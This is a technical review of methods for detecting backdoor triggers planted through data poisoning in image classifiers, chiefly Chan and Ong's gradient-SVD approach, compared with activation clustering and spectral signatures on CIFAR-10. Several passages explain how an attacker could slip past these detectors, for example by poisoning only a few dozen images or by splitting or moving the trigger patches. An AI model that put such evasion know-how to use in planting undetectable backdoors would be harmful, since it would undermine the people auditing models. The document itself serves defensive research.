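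Grosse and colleagues call this backdoor smoothing. They measured how often predicted labels changed, not gradients, so their result limits the size of the gradient only indirectly. The margin is the target class's score minus the next-highest score. Noise with standard deviation σ at each pixel changes the margin by roughly σ times the length of the margin's gradient. With a margin of 10, a gradient of length 20 and σ = 0.1, the typical change is 2. The margin would have to fall by five times that amount for the label to change, so W would almost certainly be 0 even though the function is steep.

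A low W could therefore come from a large margin, a gentle slope or both. With a large margin and a steep slope, the loss gradient is tiny for the target label and large for the base label, as in the frog example. If the slope is gentle, both gradients are small, and triggered images may even have shorter gradients than clean ones. Gradient length is therefore an unreliable way to find triggered images, even if trigger neurons exist.

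The CIFAR-10 comparison has another weakness. Grosse and colleagues stopped training early, at about 60% clean accuracy, to keep overfitting from affecting the result, although the backdoors generally worked on more than 99% of triggered images. At that accuracy, many clean images are probably near a class boundary, where noise easily changes the label. Chan and Ong's networks were at least 95% accurate on clean images, so the contrast there could be smaller. A low W also doesn't prove that a network has a backdoor, because patterns made by trigger inversion lowered W too, even when they were made for networks without one.

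### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues propose, replaces the gradient at one image with an average over noisy copies of it. If M(x) is the gradient map of image *x*, then

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + gₖ)

where each gₖ is a fresh image of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ at every pixel. Smilkov and colleagues found that σ between 10% and 20% of the range of pixel values usually gave the clearest maps and that more than 50 copies made little visible difference. They judged the maps by eye, since they had no way to know which pixels a network really used. Fifty copies also mean fifty backward passes.

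The averaging removes the jumps from switching units if those jumps happen over distances shorter than the noise. Suppose the gradient along some direction varies as sin(ωt), where *t* is the distance moved. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ turns this into exp(−σ²ω²/2) sin(ωt). A ripple with a wavelength of about 2σ shrinks to 1% of its height, while one with a wavelength of about 21σ keeps 96%.

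SmoothGrad does smooth the gradient, although *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (Seo, Choe and colleagues, 2018) concludes that it does not. The paper expands the average as a Taylor series, gets the original gradient plus terms in its higher derivatives, and bases its conclusion on the lack of a separate smoothing term. But the higher-derivative terms do the smoothing, and for the sine wave the series adds up to exactly the shrunken wave above. The expansion also assumes a function with many continuous derivatives. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its higher derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and the series would wrongly predict that adding noise changes nothing.

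The order of averaging and taking absolute values matters in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines SmoothGrad as the average of the gradients' absolute values, whereas Smilkov and colleagues average the signed values and may take absolute values afterwards for display. Taking absolute values first preserves the fluctuations that averaging is meant to cancel. For example, if a pixel's derivative is +1 in half the copies and −1 in the other half, the average of the signed values is 0, but the average of the absolute values is 1.

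VarGrad uses the same noisy copies but computes the variance of the gradient at each pixel:

VarGrad(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + gₖ)² − [(1/n) Σₖ M(x + gₖ)]²

VarGrad uses the fluctuations as the measure of importance instead of removing them. Seo and colleagues argue that it is independent of the gradient. A linear function's gradient, for example, never changes, so its variance is 0 however steep the function is. VarGrad would therefore miss a trigger neuron that stays on in every noisy copy, but it could find one that the noise sometimes switches off. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) defines both SmoothGrad and VarGrad for any explanation map M, including the one described next.

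### Averaging along a path

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, are a remedy for saturation. Instead of staying near the image, they average over a straight line from a baseline image x̄, usually black, to the image itself. For an output F, the value at pixel *i* is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, an average over equally spaced steps replaces the integral, as in *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020). Sundararajan and colleagues say this takes 20 to 300 gradient computations. The values for all pixels add up to F(x) − F(x̄), so if the output changed along the line from x̄ to x, the method must assign that change to some pixels, even if the function is flat at x.

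The factor in front of the integral can hide some triggers. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates the formula into this factor, which is the pixel's distance from the baseline, and the accumulated gradient. If the distance is zero, the pixel scores zero whatever its gradient, so a black patch scores zero against a black baseline. The ideal baseline would be the same image without the trigger, but a defender who had that image would already know where the trigger was.

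The three-neuron and four-neuron classifiers show what each method does without and with saturation. The trigger sets x₁ to 5 in both, but the four-neuron output is already flat from 4 on. Applying the formulas to the output, with a baseline of all zeros for integrated gradients, gives these values:

| Method | Trigger, three neurons | Trigger, four neurons | Each ordinary feature |
|---|---|---|---|
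| Plain gradient | 0.3 | 0 | 0.01 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.01 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| VarGrad, σ = 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VarGrad, σ = 1 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.6 | 0.6 | about 0.01 in size |

SmoothGrad recovers the saturated trigger only if the noise is strong enough to move some copies back onto the slope. Integrated gradients recover the trigger in both versions because the line from the baseline has to cross the slope. VarGrad gives the saturated trigger a higher value than the unsaturated one because noise is more likely to move the saturated x₁ across a point where the slope changes. The ordinary features are unrealistic here because their gradient is the same in every copy, which would not happen in a deep network.

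### What remains after averaging

No amount of averaging around one image removes the gradient of its ordinary features. Write the gradient at the *k*th noisy copy as

zₖ = μ + r + hₖ

where μ is the trigger signal, r is the gradient that the image's ordinary features carry, and hₖ is the part that fluctuates from copy to copy. Every copy shows the same ship with the same trigger. Averaging *n* copies shrinks the fluctuating part by a factor of about √n, but it leaves μ and r as they were.

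Suppose the three parts are perpendicular, with lengths 1, 2 and 2. The cosine between a single gradient and the trigger signal is then 1/√(1 + 4 + 4) = 0.33, close to the better averages for Chan and Ong's overlays. Averaging over 50 copies raises it to 0.44, and infinitely many copies would raise it only to 0.45. Integrated gradients have the same limitation, because the line from a black image to a triggered ship passes through darker versions of the same ship. Cancelling r requires images with different ordinary features but the same trigger.

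## How does combining gradients from many images recover the trigger?

If an attacker puts the same trigger on 500 different images of ships and labels them "frog", combining the gradients from those images can bring out the trigger, because it is what the images share while the ships vary. But the defender has 5,500 images labelled "frog" and does not know which of them are ships. Chan and Ong therefore use singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of factorising a matrix, to look for a direction that only some of the gradients share.

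### The signal-plus-noise model

Take a random image labelled as the target class. Chan and Ong write its input gradient as

z = θμ + g

Here μ is the trigger signal, and θ is 1 if the image is poisoned, which happens with probability ε, and 0 otherwise. The noise g is everything other than the trigger signal, including the gradient of ordinary features and the jumps from switching units. It is independent of θ, and its values at the *n* colour values are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance σ².

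The method uses the second-moment matrix Σ = E[zzᵀ], where E denotes an average over images. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the average product of the gradients at values *i* and *j*. Multiplying out gives

Σ = E[θ²] μμᵀ + E[θ] (μ E[g]ᵀ + E[g] μᵀ) + E[ggᵀ] = εμμᵀ + σ²I

where I is the identity matrix. The first term is εμμᵀ because θ² equals θ, which averages ε. The middle term disappears because the noise has mean 0.

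An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalue is the stretching factor. Chan and Ong's Theorem 4.1 states that μ is the eigenvector of Σ with the largest eigenvalue whenever ε and the length ‖μ‖ are both above zero. To prove it, multiply Σ by μ, and then by any vector *v* perpendicular to μ:

Σμ = εμ(μᵀμ) + σ²μ = (ε‖μ‖² + σ²) μ
Σv = εμ(μᵀv) + σ²v = σ²v

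The eigenvalue for μ is ε‖μ‖² + σ², and every other eigenvalue is σ².

Each eigenvalue is the average of the gradients' squared projections onto its direction. Suppose σ is 1 and *n* is 3,072, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph, so the noise in one gradient has a typical length of √3,072 = 55.4. Let the trigger signal have a length of 5.54, which gives it 1% of the noise's energy (squared length). An overlay trigger whose signal is spread evenly adds only 0.1 at each colour value, too little to see in a single gradient. A one-pixel dot adds 3.2 at each of three values, but about four of the 3,072 noise values would be at least that large by chance.

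The average squared projection is 1 in every direction perpendicular to μ. Along μ, it is 1 + 30.7/11 = 3.79 when one image in 11 is poisoned. A signal with 1% of the energy can almost quadruple the average because the signal lies in one direction, while the noise is spread over 3,072.

### The procedure step by step

To apply the theorem to a class, the defender does the following:

1. Choose one label for the loss and compute the input gradient of every image in the class.
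2. Divide each gradient by its length.
3. Subtract the average gradient of the class from each one.
4. Stack the *N* results as the rows of a matrix M, which has one column per colour value.
5. Compute the SVD of M and keep the first right singular vector, *v*.

The vector *v* is the unit vector that maximizes the sum of squared projections of the rows of M onto it. It is the top eigenvector of MᵀM/N, the second-moment matrix of the *N* gradients. The defender's estimate of the trigger is *v* displayed as an image. Multiplying M by *v* gives one projection per image, and Chan and Ong use these projections to separate poisoned images from clean ones.

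Averaging the gradients and drawing the result would be simpler, but it can hide the trigger. If the clean gradients have a nonzero average *c* because all the frogs share some features, the class average is about *c* + εμ, which reduces the trigger signal to an eleventh of its length. If *c* is as long as μ, the picture mostly shows frog features. Subtracting the average from each gradient doesn't help, because the remaining gradients average exactly zero.

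The squared projections survive the subtraction. Poisoned gradients now contain (1 − ε)μ and clean ones contain −εμ, so the signal term in the second-moment matrix becomes

[ε(1 − ε)² + (1 − ε)ε²] μμᵀ = ε(1 − ε) μμᵀ

With one image in 11 poisoned, this is only 9% smaller than before, and *c* no longer appears. Squaring also helps if the slope at the trigger is positive in some images and negative in others, because those slopes cancel in a plain average.

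Chan and Ong describe the subtraction in their text but omit it from their printed algorithms. After finding the suspected poisoned images, they also apply the SVD to those images alone. Subtracting the average there would remove the whole trigger signal, because ε is 1 and so ε(1 − ε) is 0.

### How strong does the trigger signal have to be?

Theorem 4.1 describes an average over infinitely many images, for which any signal is strong enough to recover the trigger. A defender has a limited number of images, so the noise is larger in some directions by chance, and the SVD can pick one of those instead of the trigger's direction. In the example, all 3,072 eigenvalues of pure noise would be 1 with unlimited images, but with 5,500 images they range from about 0.06 to 3.05.

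Statisticians call this setting a spiked covariance model: all eigenvalues are equal except for a few larger ones, the spikes. A spike has to exceed a threshold before it separates from the noise. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, established this for complex Gaussian data, and Baik and Silverstein (2006), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, extended it to real and non-Gaussian data. In Chan and Ong's notation, the condition is

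ε‖μ‖²/σ² > √(n/N)

For 5,500 images, 500 of them poisoned, the right side is √(3,072/5,500) = 0.747. Dividing by ε = 1/11 gives ‖μ‖² > 8.22σ². The noise in one gradient has energy 3,072σ², so the trigger signal's energy must be at least 8.22/3,072, or 0.27%, of that. Below that level, the first singular vector is essentially unrelated to the trigger, even though Theorem 4.1 still holds.

Crossing the threshold does not make the estimate accurate straight away. Johnstone and Yang (2018), in *Notes on asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for spiked covariance models*, give a formula for the accuracy, which Paul had derived in 2007 for Gaussian data. Write *s* for ε‖μ‖²/σ² and γ for *n*/*N*. As *n* and *N* grow in proportion, the squared cosine between *v* and the true μ approaches

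(1 − γ/s²) / (1 + γ/s) if s > √γ, and 0 otherwise.

With 1% of the noise energy, *s* is 30.7/11 = 2.79 and γ is 0.559. The squared cosine is (1 − 0.072)/(1 + 0.200) = 0.77, so the cosine is 0.88. The top eigenvalue computed from the images would be about 4.55, clearly above the 3.05 that noise alone can produce.

Johnstone and Yang's version fits this problem well because it allows a non-Gaussian signal, and a trigger that is either present or absent is far from Gaussian. It requires the signal to have mean zero, so the defender must subtract the class average, which lowers *s* to 2.54 and the cosine to 0.87.

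The table shows the cosine between μ and each of three estimates made without the subtraction. The figures for the plain average are too high because they were calculated on the assumption that the clean gradients average to zero.

| Trigger energy as a share of noise energy | One gradient | Plain average of the class | First singular vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.3% | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
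| 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The plain average is better for the very weakest signals, since it has no threshold, but the singular vector soon overtakes it.

The threshold depends on the length of μ, not on how many pixels it covers, so one method can work for both dots and overlays. The required share of the noise energy, 1/(ε√(nN)), rises to 0.5% if the attacker poisons 250 images and to 2.6% if he poisons 50. An attacker who poisons only a few dozen images may therefore escape this method.

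Chan and Ong's measurements suggest that their triggers were strong enough. If the direction shared by the poisoned images were the true μ, even the overlay with the lowest average cosine, 0.093, would have a trigger signal with 0.9% of the noise energy. The formula would give a cosine of 0.86 for the first singular vector. This estimate is optimistic, because the shared direction may also contain gradient common to all ships.

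### Ordinary features also have a top direction

Real gradients vary more in some directions than in others, even in a network without a backdoor, whereas the noise in the model is equally strong in every direction. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) used a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found the smallest change to each validation image that altered the predicted label. Such a change is perpendicular to the boundary between two classes, so it points along the gradient of the difference between their scores. The paper scaled each change to length 1, combined the changes into a matrix and computed its singular values. These fell quickly compared with those of random vectors, which means that a few directions accounted for much of the variation.

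Those directions also affected the network's predictions on new images. A random vector of length 2,000 changed about 10% of the labels, but a vector of the same length chosen at random from the span of the first 100 singular vectors changed nearly 38%. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) analyses almost the same calculation as Chan and Ong's, taking the top eigenvector of the second-moment matrix of unit-length gradients, but uses it to explain how one perturbation can fool a classifier on many clean images. A large top singular value therefore shows only that many images share a sensitive direction, which need not be a trigger.

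The top direction can also reflect what the network was trained to recognise. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) compares the average of zzᵀ for trained networks with WᵀW, where W holds the weights of the first layer. The correlation between the two matrices was above 0.97 on various classification tasks. So for a class of clean frog images, the top singular vector should reflect whatever the network uses to recognise frogs.

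If C is the covariance matrix of this structured noise, the second-moment matrix becomes εμμᵀ + C, and μ may no longer be its top eigenvector. In the running example, the average squared projection along μ is 3.79. If ordinary features raise the average squared projection to 5 along some direction perpendicular to μ, the first singular vector shows those features and the trigger appears only in the second. If the value were 3.79 along both directions, any mixture of the two would be an equally good top eigenvector, and the defender might see a blend of trigger and frog.

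Correlated noise also changes the detection threshold. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) shows that when a small number of signals are added to a large noise matrix, the threshold depends on how the noise's singular values are distributed. The 0.27% figure is therefore correct for the model but only a rough guide for a real network.

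θ and g are also not really independent, because the poisoned images are ships and most of the clean ones are frogs, so their ordinary gradients differ on average. The difference between the average ship gradient and the average frog gradient behaves exactly like μ in the calculation. This may help the defender find the ships, but it contaminates the picture of the trigger. One could measure the contamination by mislabelling ships without adding a trigger and looking at the first singular vector.

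### What the recovered patterns looked like

Despite these objections, the method produced recognisable triggers. Chan and Ong plotted the first singular vector for nine overlay triggers and nine single-dot triggers, each in a ResNet-18 trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. They report that the vector resembled the trigger in both position and content, showing the shapes of the added photograph for an overlay and picking out the altered pixel for a dot. They judged the resemblance only by eye.

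They also computed the first singular vector for only the clean images of the target class, in the same backdoored networks, and it did not resemble the trigger. The patterns are therefore unlikely to have come from ordinary target-class features. The result is also consistent with the idea that trigger neurons are off for clean images. The base class may still have contributed to the patterns, because removing the poisoned images also removes all the ships.

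After separating the suspected poisoned images from the rest, Chan and Ong recomputed the vector from the suspected images alone and found that it looked more like the real trigger. The model predicts this improvement. With 500 poisoned images and no clean ones, the threshold falls from 0.27% to 0.08% of the noise energy, and at 1% the cosine rises from 0.88 to 0.91.

A dot should be much easier to recognise than an overlay at the same cosine. At a cosine of 0.88, the remaining error has a length of about 0.48, spread over all 3,072 colour values. An overlay's signal is spread just as widely, so at a typical value it is about 1.9 times as strong as the error. A dot's signal is concentrated in three values, where it is about 60 times as strong as the error.

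Even an accurate vector *v* is not a copy of the trigger. An SVD does not fix the sign, so *v* and −*v* are equally valid, and light and dark areas may be swapped. Because *v* always has length 1, we cannot tell from it whether the attacker blended the pattern at 20% or 50%. A gradient also shows which changes affect the loss, so if the network has learned to recognise an overlay from one corner of the added photograph, only that corner should appear.

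### Triggers that differ from image to image

The method depends on μ being the same in all poisoned images. Suppose instead that each of the 500 poisoned images had its own trigger signal, and that these signals all had norm ‖μ‖ and were perpendicular to one another. Each signal would contribute ‖μ‖²/N to one eigenvalue, while a shared signal would contribute 500 times as much. Each would need roughly 1.3 times the energy of the noise to stand out, according to the formula for a single spike. A signal that strong might already be visible in a single gradient.

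This is the extreme case, and input-specific triggers such as SSBA's may still have something in common. But the calculation also applies to simpler evasions. An attacker who splits the 500 images equally among five unrelated patches cuts the signal in each eigenvalue to a fifth, which raises the threshold from 0.27% to 1.3%. Moving one patch around the image has a similar effect, because the gradient moves with it.

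Triggers that look different in the pixels may still activate the same hidden features, so a defender could compare gradients further inside the network. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) compares the directions of gradients with respect to hidden activations. *GradSentry* (2026), a method for filtering the data used to fine-tune language models, analyzes each example without comparing it to others. It computes the 16 largest singular values of the gradient of the example's loss with respect to a weight matrix and measures how evenly they are distributed. Neither method gives a map of the input, so a defender who uses them to find poisoned examples still has to locate the trigger.

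### The clustering guarantee

Chan and Ong also offer a guarantee for separating poisoned from clean images by their projections onto *v*. Their Theorem 5.1 assumes that every gradient has length 1. It contains a tolerance *t* between 0 and 1 and two unspecified positive constants, c₁ and c₂. The number of misclassified images is at most

c₂Nt [1/‖μ‖ + σ²/(ε‖μ‖³)]

with a probability of at least

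1 − 2n exp(−c₁Nt²λ/(1 + λ)), where λ = ε‖μ‖² + σ².

The proof first bounds the distance between the second-moment matrix of *N* images and Σ. It then uses the Davis–Kahan theorem, which bounds how far an eigenvector can rotate when its matrix changes slightly. The gap between the largest eigenvalue and the others is ε‖μ‖², so a stronger trigger signal keeps *v* closer to μ.

Chan and Ong conclude that the error bound goes to zero as ‖μ‖ grows without limit. But in their model μ is the average gradient of the poisoned images, so if every gradient has length 1, ‖μ‖ cannot exceed 1. The expression in square brackets is therefore never below 1, however strong the trigger.

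Taken literally, the assumptions rule out any trigger signal. A clean gradient consists only of noise, so its expected squared length is nσ². The expected squared length of a poisoned gradient is ‖μ‖² + nσ². Both must equal 1, so ‖μ‖ = 0. Assuming less noise for poisoned images than for clean ones repairs the model, but ‖μ‖ still cannot exceed 1.

The guarantee is also too weak to be useful at realistic sizes. After scaling to length 1, the running example has a ‖μ‖ of about 0.1 and a σ² of about 1/3,072, so the expression in brackets is about 13.6. If both constants were 1 and *t* had its maximum value of 1, the theorem would allow up to 75,000 errors among 5,500 images, and its lower limit on the probability would be negative. A smaller *t* would reduce the limit on errors but push the limit on the probability even lower. Guaranteeing an error rate of 10% with any positive probability would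 require about 130 million images in the class, even though marking every image as clean gives an error rate of only 9%.

The proof has another gap. It treats each image's projection as equal to its group's average, so it accounts for the error in *v* but not the noise in individual gradients. That noise is easy to include in the original model if we assume the defender knows μ exactly. In the running example, the clean projections have mean 0, the poisoned ones have mean 5.54, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold halfway between the means would misclassify about 0.3% of the images, even though a single gradient has a cosine of only 0.1 with μ.

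## How well did the combined gradient find poisoned images and their classes?

Chan and Ong ran 18 main experiments, each with a ResNet-18 trained on a poisoned copy of CIFAR-10. They used nine pairs of base and target classes: eight from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018), which proposed an earlier defence, and one they added. They attacked each pair once with an overlay and once with a dot. The overlay was a random photograph, at 20% opacity, from CIFAR-100, which has different classes from CIFAR-10. The dot was one pixel with a random position and colour. Each attack poisoned 500 images, a tenth of the base class.

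The backdoors worked, and the dots worked more reliably than the overlays. Accuracy on triggered images of the base class was only 0.4% to 3.0% for dots and 1.2% to 16.6% for overlays.

Chan and Ong ran 36 further experiments, half with only 5% of the base class poisoned and half with VGG-19, an older network design without skip connections. They report how well retraining removed the backdoor in these experiments, but not how many poisoned images they found.

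### Splitting a class by its projections

If the theory is right, the clean images' projections onto the recovered vector *v* lie near zero and the poisoned images' projections lie around some other value. Chan and Ong separate the two groups with a Gaussian mixture model, which fits two bell curves to the projections and assigns each image to the more likely curve. They mark the smaller group as poisoned.

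The table gives the sensitivity, which is the percentage of the 500 poisoned images that ended up in the marked group. It also includes results for activation clustering, a rival method that uses hidden activations instead of gradients.

| Base → target | Overlay: target label | Overlay: base label | Overlay: activation clustering | Dot: target label | Dot: base label | Dot: activation clustering |
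|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat → dog | 63.8 | 94.6 | 46.6 | 86.6 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Ship → frog | 93.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 67.0 | 88.6 | 92.0 |
| Car → cat | 74.4 | 95.6 | 93.4 | 92.4 | 99.0 | 97.4 |
| Airplane → bird | 84.2 | 89.8 | 13.0 | 70.0 | 84.4 | 25.4 |
| Horse → deer | 73.4 | 87.4 | 70.8 | 83.6 | 99.0 | 92.4 |
| Truck → bird | 68.8 | 95.4 | 79.8 | 99.2 | 100 | 44.6 |
| Cat → horse | 94.2 | 95.8 | 6.4 | 92.0 | 95.8 | 97.2 |
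| Dog → cat | 83.8 | 89.2 | 45.2 | 83.2 | 94.0 | 59.0 |
| Car → dog | 61.6 | 93.6 | 94.2 | 96.8 | 99.8 | 91.0 |

With the base class as the loss label, sensitivity was 87.4% to 96.0% for overlays and 84.4% to 100% for dots. Specificity, the share of clean images left unmarked, was at least 96.8% in every case. The method therefore worked on both kinds of trigger, despite their very different sizes.

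The choice of label made a large difference for some pairs. In the car-to-dog overlay, using the base label instead of the target label reduced the number of missed poisoned images from 192 to 32 and the number of clean images wrongly marked as poisoned from 735 to 20. Sensitivity was higher with the base label in all 18 experiments, as one would expect if that label isolates the contrast between the two classes.

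The method missed some poisoned images even in its better results. In the horse-to-deer overlay, it found 437 and missed 63, and about a fifth of the images it marked were clean. Attackers have planted backdoors with about 50 poisoned images in much larger datasets, so deleting only the marked images and retraining might not remove the backdoor.

### Comparison with activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a network puts a clean image of a frog and a triggered image of a ship in the same class for different reasons, and that its hidden activations should differ as a result. They recorded the last hidden layer's activations for every image in a class, compressed them to ten numbers per image, and used k-means clustering to divide the images into two groups. On MNIST with 10%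 of the data poisoned, this method sorted 99.97% of the images correctly. It made no errors on traffic signs or film reviews.

It did much worse in Chan and Ong's tests. Its average sensitivity was 61% for overlays and 75% for dots, compared with 93% and 95% for gradients under the base label. It also marked more than a quarter of the clean images on average, while the gradient method marked less than 1%. It had the higher sensitivity in four of the 18 cases, but in three of those it marked more than a quarter of the clean images.

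In the cat-to-horse overlay, activation clustering marked 2,040 clean horses as poisoned, but only 32 of the 500 poisoned cats. It must have split the images by some ordinary difference between photographs of horses, which left nearly all the cats in the unmarked group.

Chan and Ong suspect that CIFAR-10 classes are too alike for the method, since cats resemble dogs more than a stop sign resembles a speed limit sign. The table partly supports this, since activation clustering was accurate on both measures only when the base class was cars and the target was cats or dogs. But it did poorly when trucks were labelled as birds, even though those two classes also look very different.

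### Finding the target class

So far the defender has known which class to examine and which label to use. To find the target class, Chan and Ong repeat the procedure for all ten classes. The base class is still unknown, so they use each class's own label in the loss. They then measure the Wasserstein distance between each class's two groups, which is roughly how far the projections in one group would have to move to match those in the other. A clean class should split into two similar groups with a small distance between them, so the class with the largest distance is the suspected target.

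The true target class ranked first in all 18 experiments. Some class would rank first even in a clean dataset, so Chan and Ong's algorithm divides the largest distance by the average of the other nine and reports an attack only if the ratio exceeds a threshold τ, for which they give no value.

The ratios, calculated from the paper's tables, range from 5.0 to 34.5 for eight of the nine overlays and from 15 to 104 for eight of the nine dots. The exceptions are the car-to-dog overlay, at 1.4, and the ship-to-frog dot, at 2.4. For the car-to-dog overlay, the distance was 0.00365 for dogs, the target class, and 0.00360 for cars.

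Choosing τ requires knowing what ratios clean data produce, but Chan and Ong tested no entirely clean dataset. The nearest substitute is the eight classes in each network that were neither target nor base. In 17 of the 18 networks, the largest distance among those eight was 1.2 to 1.7 times the average of the other seven. In the remaining network, it was 2.6 times the average.

If clean datasets behave like these classes, a threshold of 3 would detect the attack in 16 of the 18 experiments and raise few false alarms. It would miss the ship-to-frog dot and the car-to-dog overlay. No sensible threshold would flag the overlay, because its ratio of 1.4 is typical of unpoisoned classes. This estimate favors the method because the threshold was chosen after seeing the results.

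The estimate leaves out the base class because it did not behave like a clean class. It had the second-largest distance in seven of the nine overlay experiments. In the truck-to-bird overlay, the distance was 0.0156 for birds and 0.0096 for trucks, while no other class exceeded 0.0037. Under Chan and Ong's argument, every class except the target should form a single cluster, which does not explain the base class's large distance. Perhaps some clean trucks activate the trigger neurons slightly.

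If a defender acts on a false alarm, they could give wrong labels to nearly half of a clean class. The mixture model always returns two groups, and Chan and Ong expect it to split a clean class almost equally. The next steps then relabel the marked images.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues did check clean data. Their most reliable test removes one of the two groups, trains a new network without it, and has that network classify the removed images. They then divide the number classified as their given label by the number classified as the most common other label. The ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.5 for clean ones, so their suggested threshold of 1 separated poisoned groups from clean ones. The test requires an extra round of training, but a defender could also apply it to groups found with gradients.

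### Finding the base class

Once they have a target class and a set of suspected images, Chan and Ong recompute the gradients of the suspected images under each of the other nine labels. For each label they find the first singular vector and average the images' projections onto it. They take the label with the largest average to be the base class.

This also gave the right answer in all 18 experiments, though sometimes by a small margin. For the cat-to-horse overlay, the average was 0.332 under the label "cat" and 0.310 under the next-best label. For the airplane-to-bird overlay, the corresponding averages were 0.321 and 0.299.

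The two attacks with the weakest evidence for the target class had some of the clearest evidence for the base class. For the car-to-dog overlay, the average projection was 0.093 under "car", 0.026 under the runner-up, and 0.012 under "dog". For the ship-to-frog dot, it was 0.278 under "ship" and 0.042 under "frog". So the trigger signal was present in both networks, but the search for the target class used a label under which it barely appeared. A defender could examine every class under every label, but this would take ten times the computation. Chan and Ong did not try this, and it might also increase the distances for clean classes.

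### Retraining with the recovered pattern

In the last stage, Chan and Ong try to remove the backdoor. They relabel the suspected images as the base class. They also compute a version of *v* for each class other than the target, multiply it by 500, and add it to all the training images in that class. If the added pattern resembles the trigger, it now appears with many different labels, and the network should stop associating it with the target class. They then train the backdoored network for one more epoch, a single pass through the modified data.

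The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy on triggered base-class images in each set of nine experiments.

| Network and share of base class poisoned | Trigger | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 10% | Overlay | 1.2–16.6% | 87.8–97.6% |
| ResNet-18, 10% | Dot | 0.4–3.0% | 81.4–98.2% |
| ResNet-18, 5% | Overlay | 5.0–49.0% | 80.0–96.3% |
| ResNet-18, 5% | Dot | 0.3–8.2% | 87.9–97.7% |
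| VGG-19, 10% | Overlay | 4.5–48.9% | 74.5–96.1% |
| VGG-19, 10% | Dot | 0.2–6.5% | 73.5–97.6% |

Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1.4 percentage points. Some of the weaker results probably reflect ordinary mistakes rather than the backdoor. After retraining against the cat-to-horse dot, for example, the ResNet-18 classified 81.4% of triggered cats correctly and only 6.1% as horses.

These results show that the full procedure works, but not that the recovered pattern is responsible. Chan and Ong do not report retraining with the relabelled images alone, and several hundred triggered images with correct labels might be enough to remove the backdoor. The pattern could also have the wrong sign, because the printed algorithm has no step to ensure the correct one.

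### The same decomposition on hidden activations

Tran and colleagues had already used an SVD to find poisoned images, but on the activations near the end of the network. Each image's score is its squared projection onto the top singular vector. They call the trace a backdoor leaves in this decomposition a spectral signature. The defender supplies an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, deletes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring images from every class, and retrains the network from scratch.

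Their guarantee is more useful than Chan and Ong's because it doesn't require vectors of a fixed length or assume equal noise in all directions. Suppose the variance in each group is at most σ² in every direction. If the squared distance between the average clean and average poisoned activations is at least 6σ²/ε, some cut-off on the projections misplaces less than a fraction ε of each group. With one image in 11 poisoned, the guarantee requires the averages to be about 8σ apart.

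The method worked well on CIFAR-10 with triggers made of a single pixel or a small X or L. When the attacker added 500 poisoned images, at most seven remained after the deletion in any ResNet experiment. With 250, between 0 and 57 remained. In the worst of these cases, the retrained network assigned the attacker's label to 2.0% of triggered images, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

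Tran and colleagues also applied the decomposition directly to the pixels, but the signal there was too weak to detect. An input gradient has as many values as the image, but it depends on what the network has learned. This may be why Chan and Ong could find a signal in the gradient.

Tran and colleagues' success with single-pixel triggers is hard to reconcile with the claim, repeated by Guo and colleagues, that hidden features separate poorly for single-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10. The method of separation may matter as much as the features. A top singular vector can pick out a small group that k-means, which fits two compact clusters, separates badly.

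Chan and Ong compared their full procedure with spectral signatures on the nine dot triggers. Their procedure left a lower attack success rate for six class pairs, spectral signatures left a lower rate for two, and the two methods tied on one. On average, spectral signatures left a slightly lower rate, 2.0% compared with 2.5%. The highest rates for spectral signatures, 7.2% and 6.7%, were for cats and dogs, where some errors would occur without any backdoor. For one of Tran and colleagues' attacks with cats as the target, a network trained on clean data labelled 7% to 8% of the triggered images as cats.

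On dot triggers, Chan and Ong's gradient method does about as well as a method that requires a rough estimate of how many images are poisoned. Not needing that estimate is a practical advantage. They report no such comparison for overlay triggers.

### Later comparisons

A limited search of the literature up to 2026 found no independent replication of these experiments. Spectral analysis of hidden features is still used, for example in *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a method for making models unlearn backdoors.

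*Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* reports the closest later test, using gradients with respect to hidden activations. Over 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, its method found 96.7% of poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged 0.17% of clean ones. It found 97.8% of images poisoned with WaNet's warps and 99.6% of those poisoned with SSBA, whose triggers differ from image to image. Unlike Chan and Ong's method, it needs at least one verified clean image per class. The paper compares it with eight other detectors, but not with Chan and Ong's.

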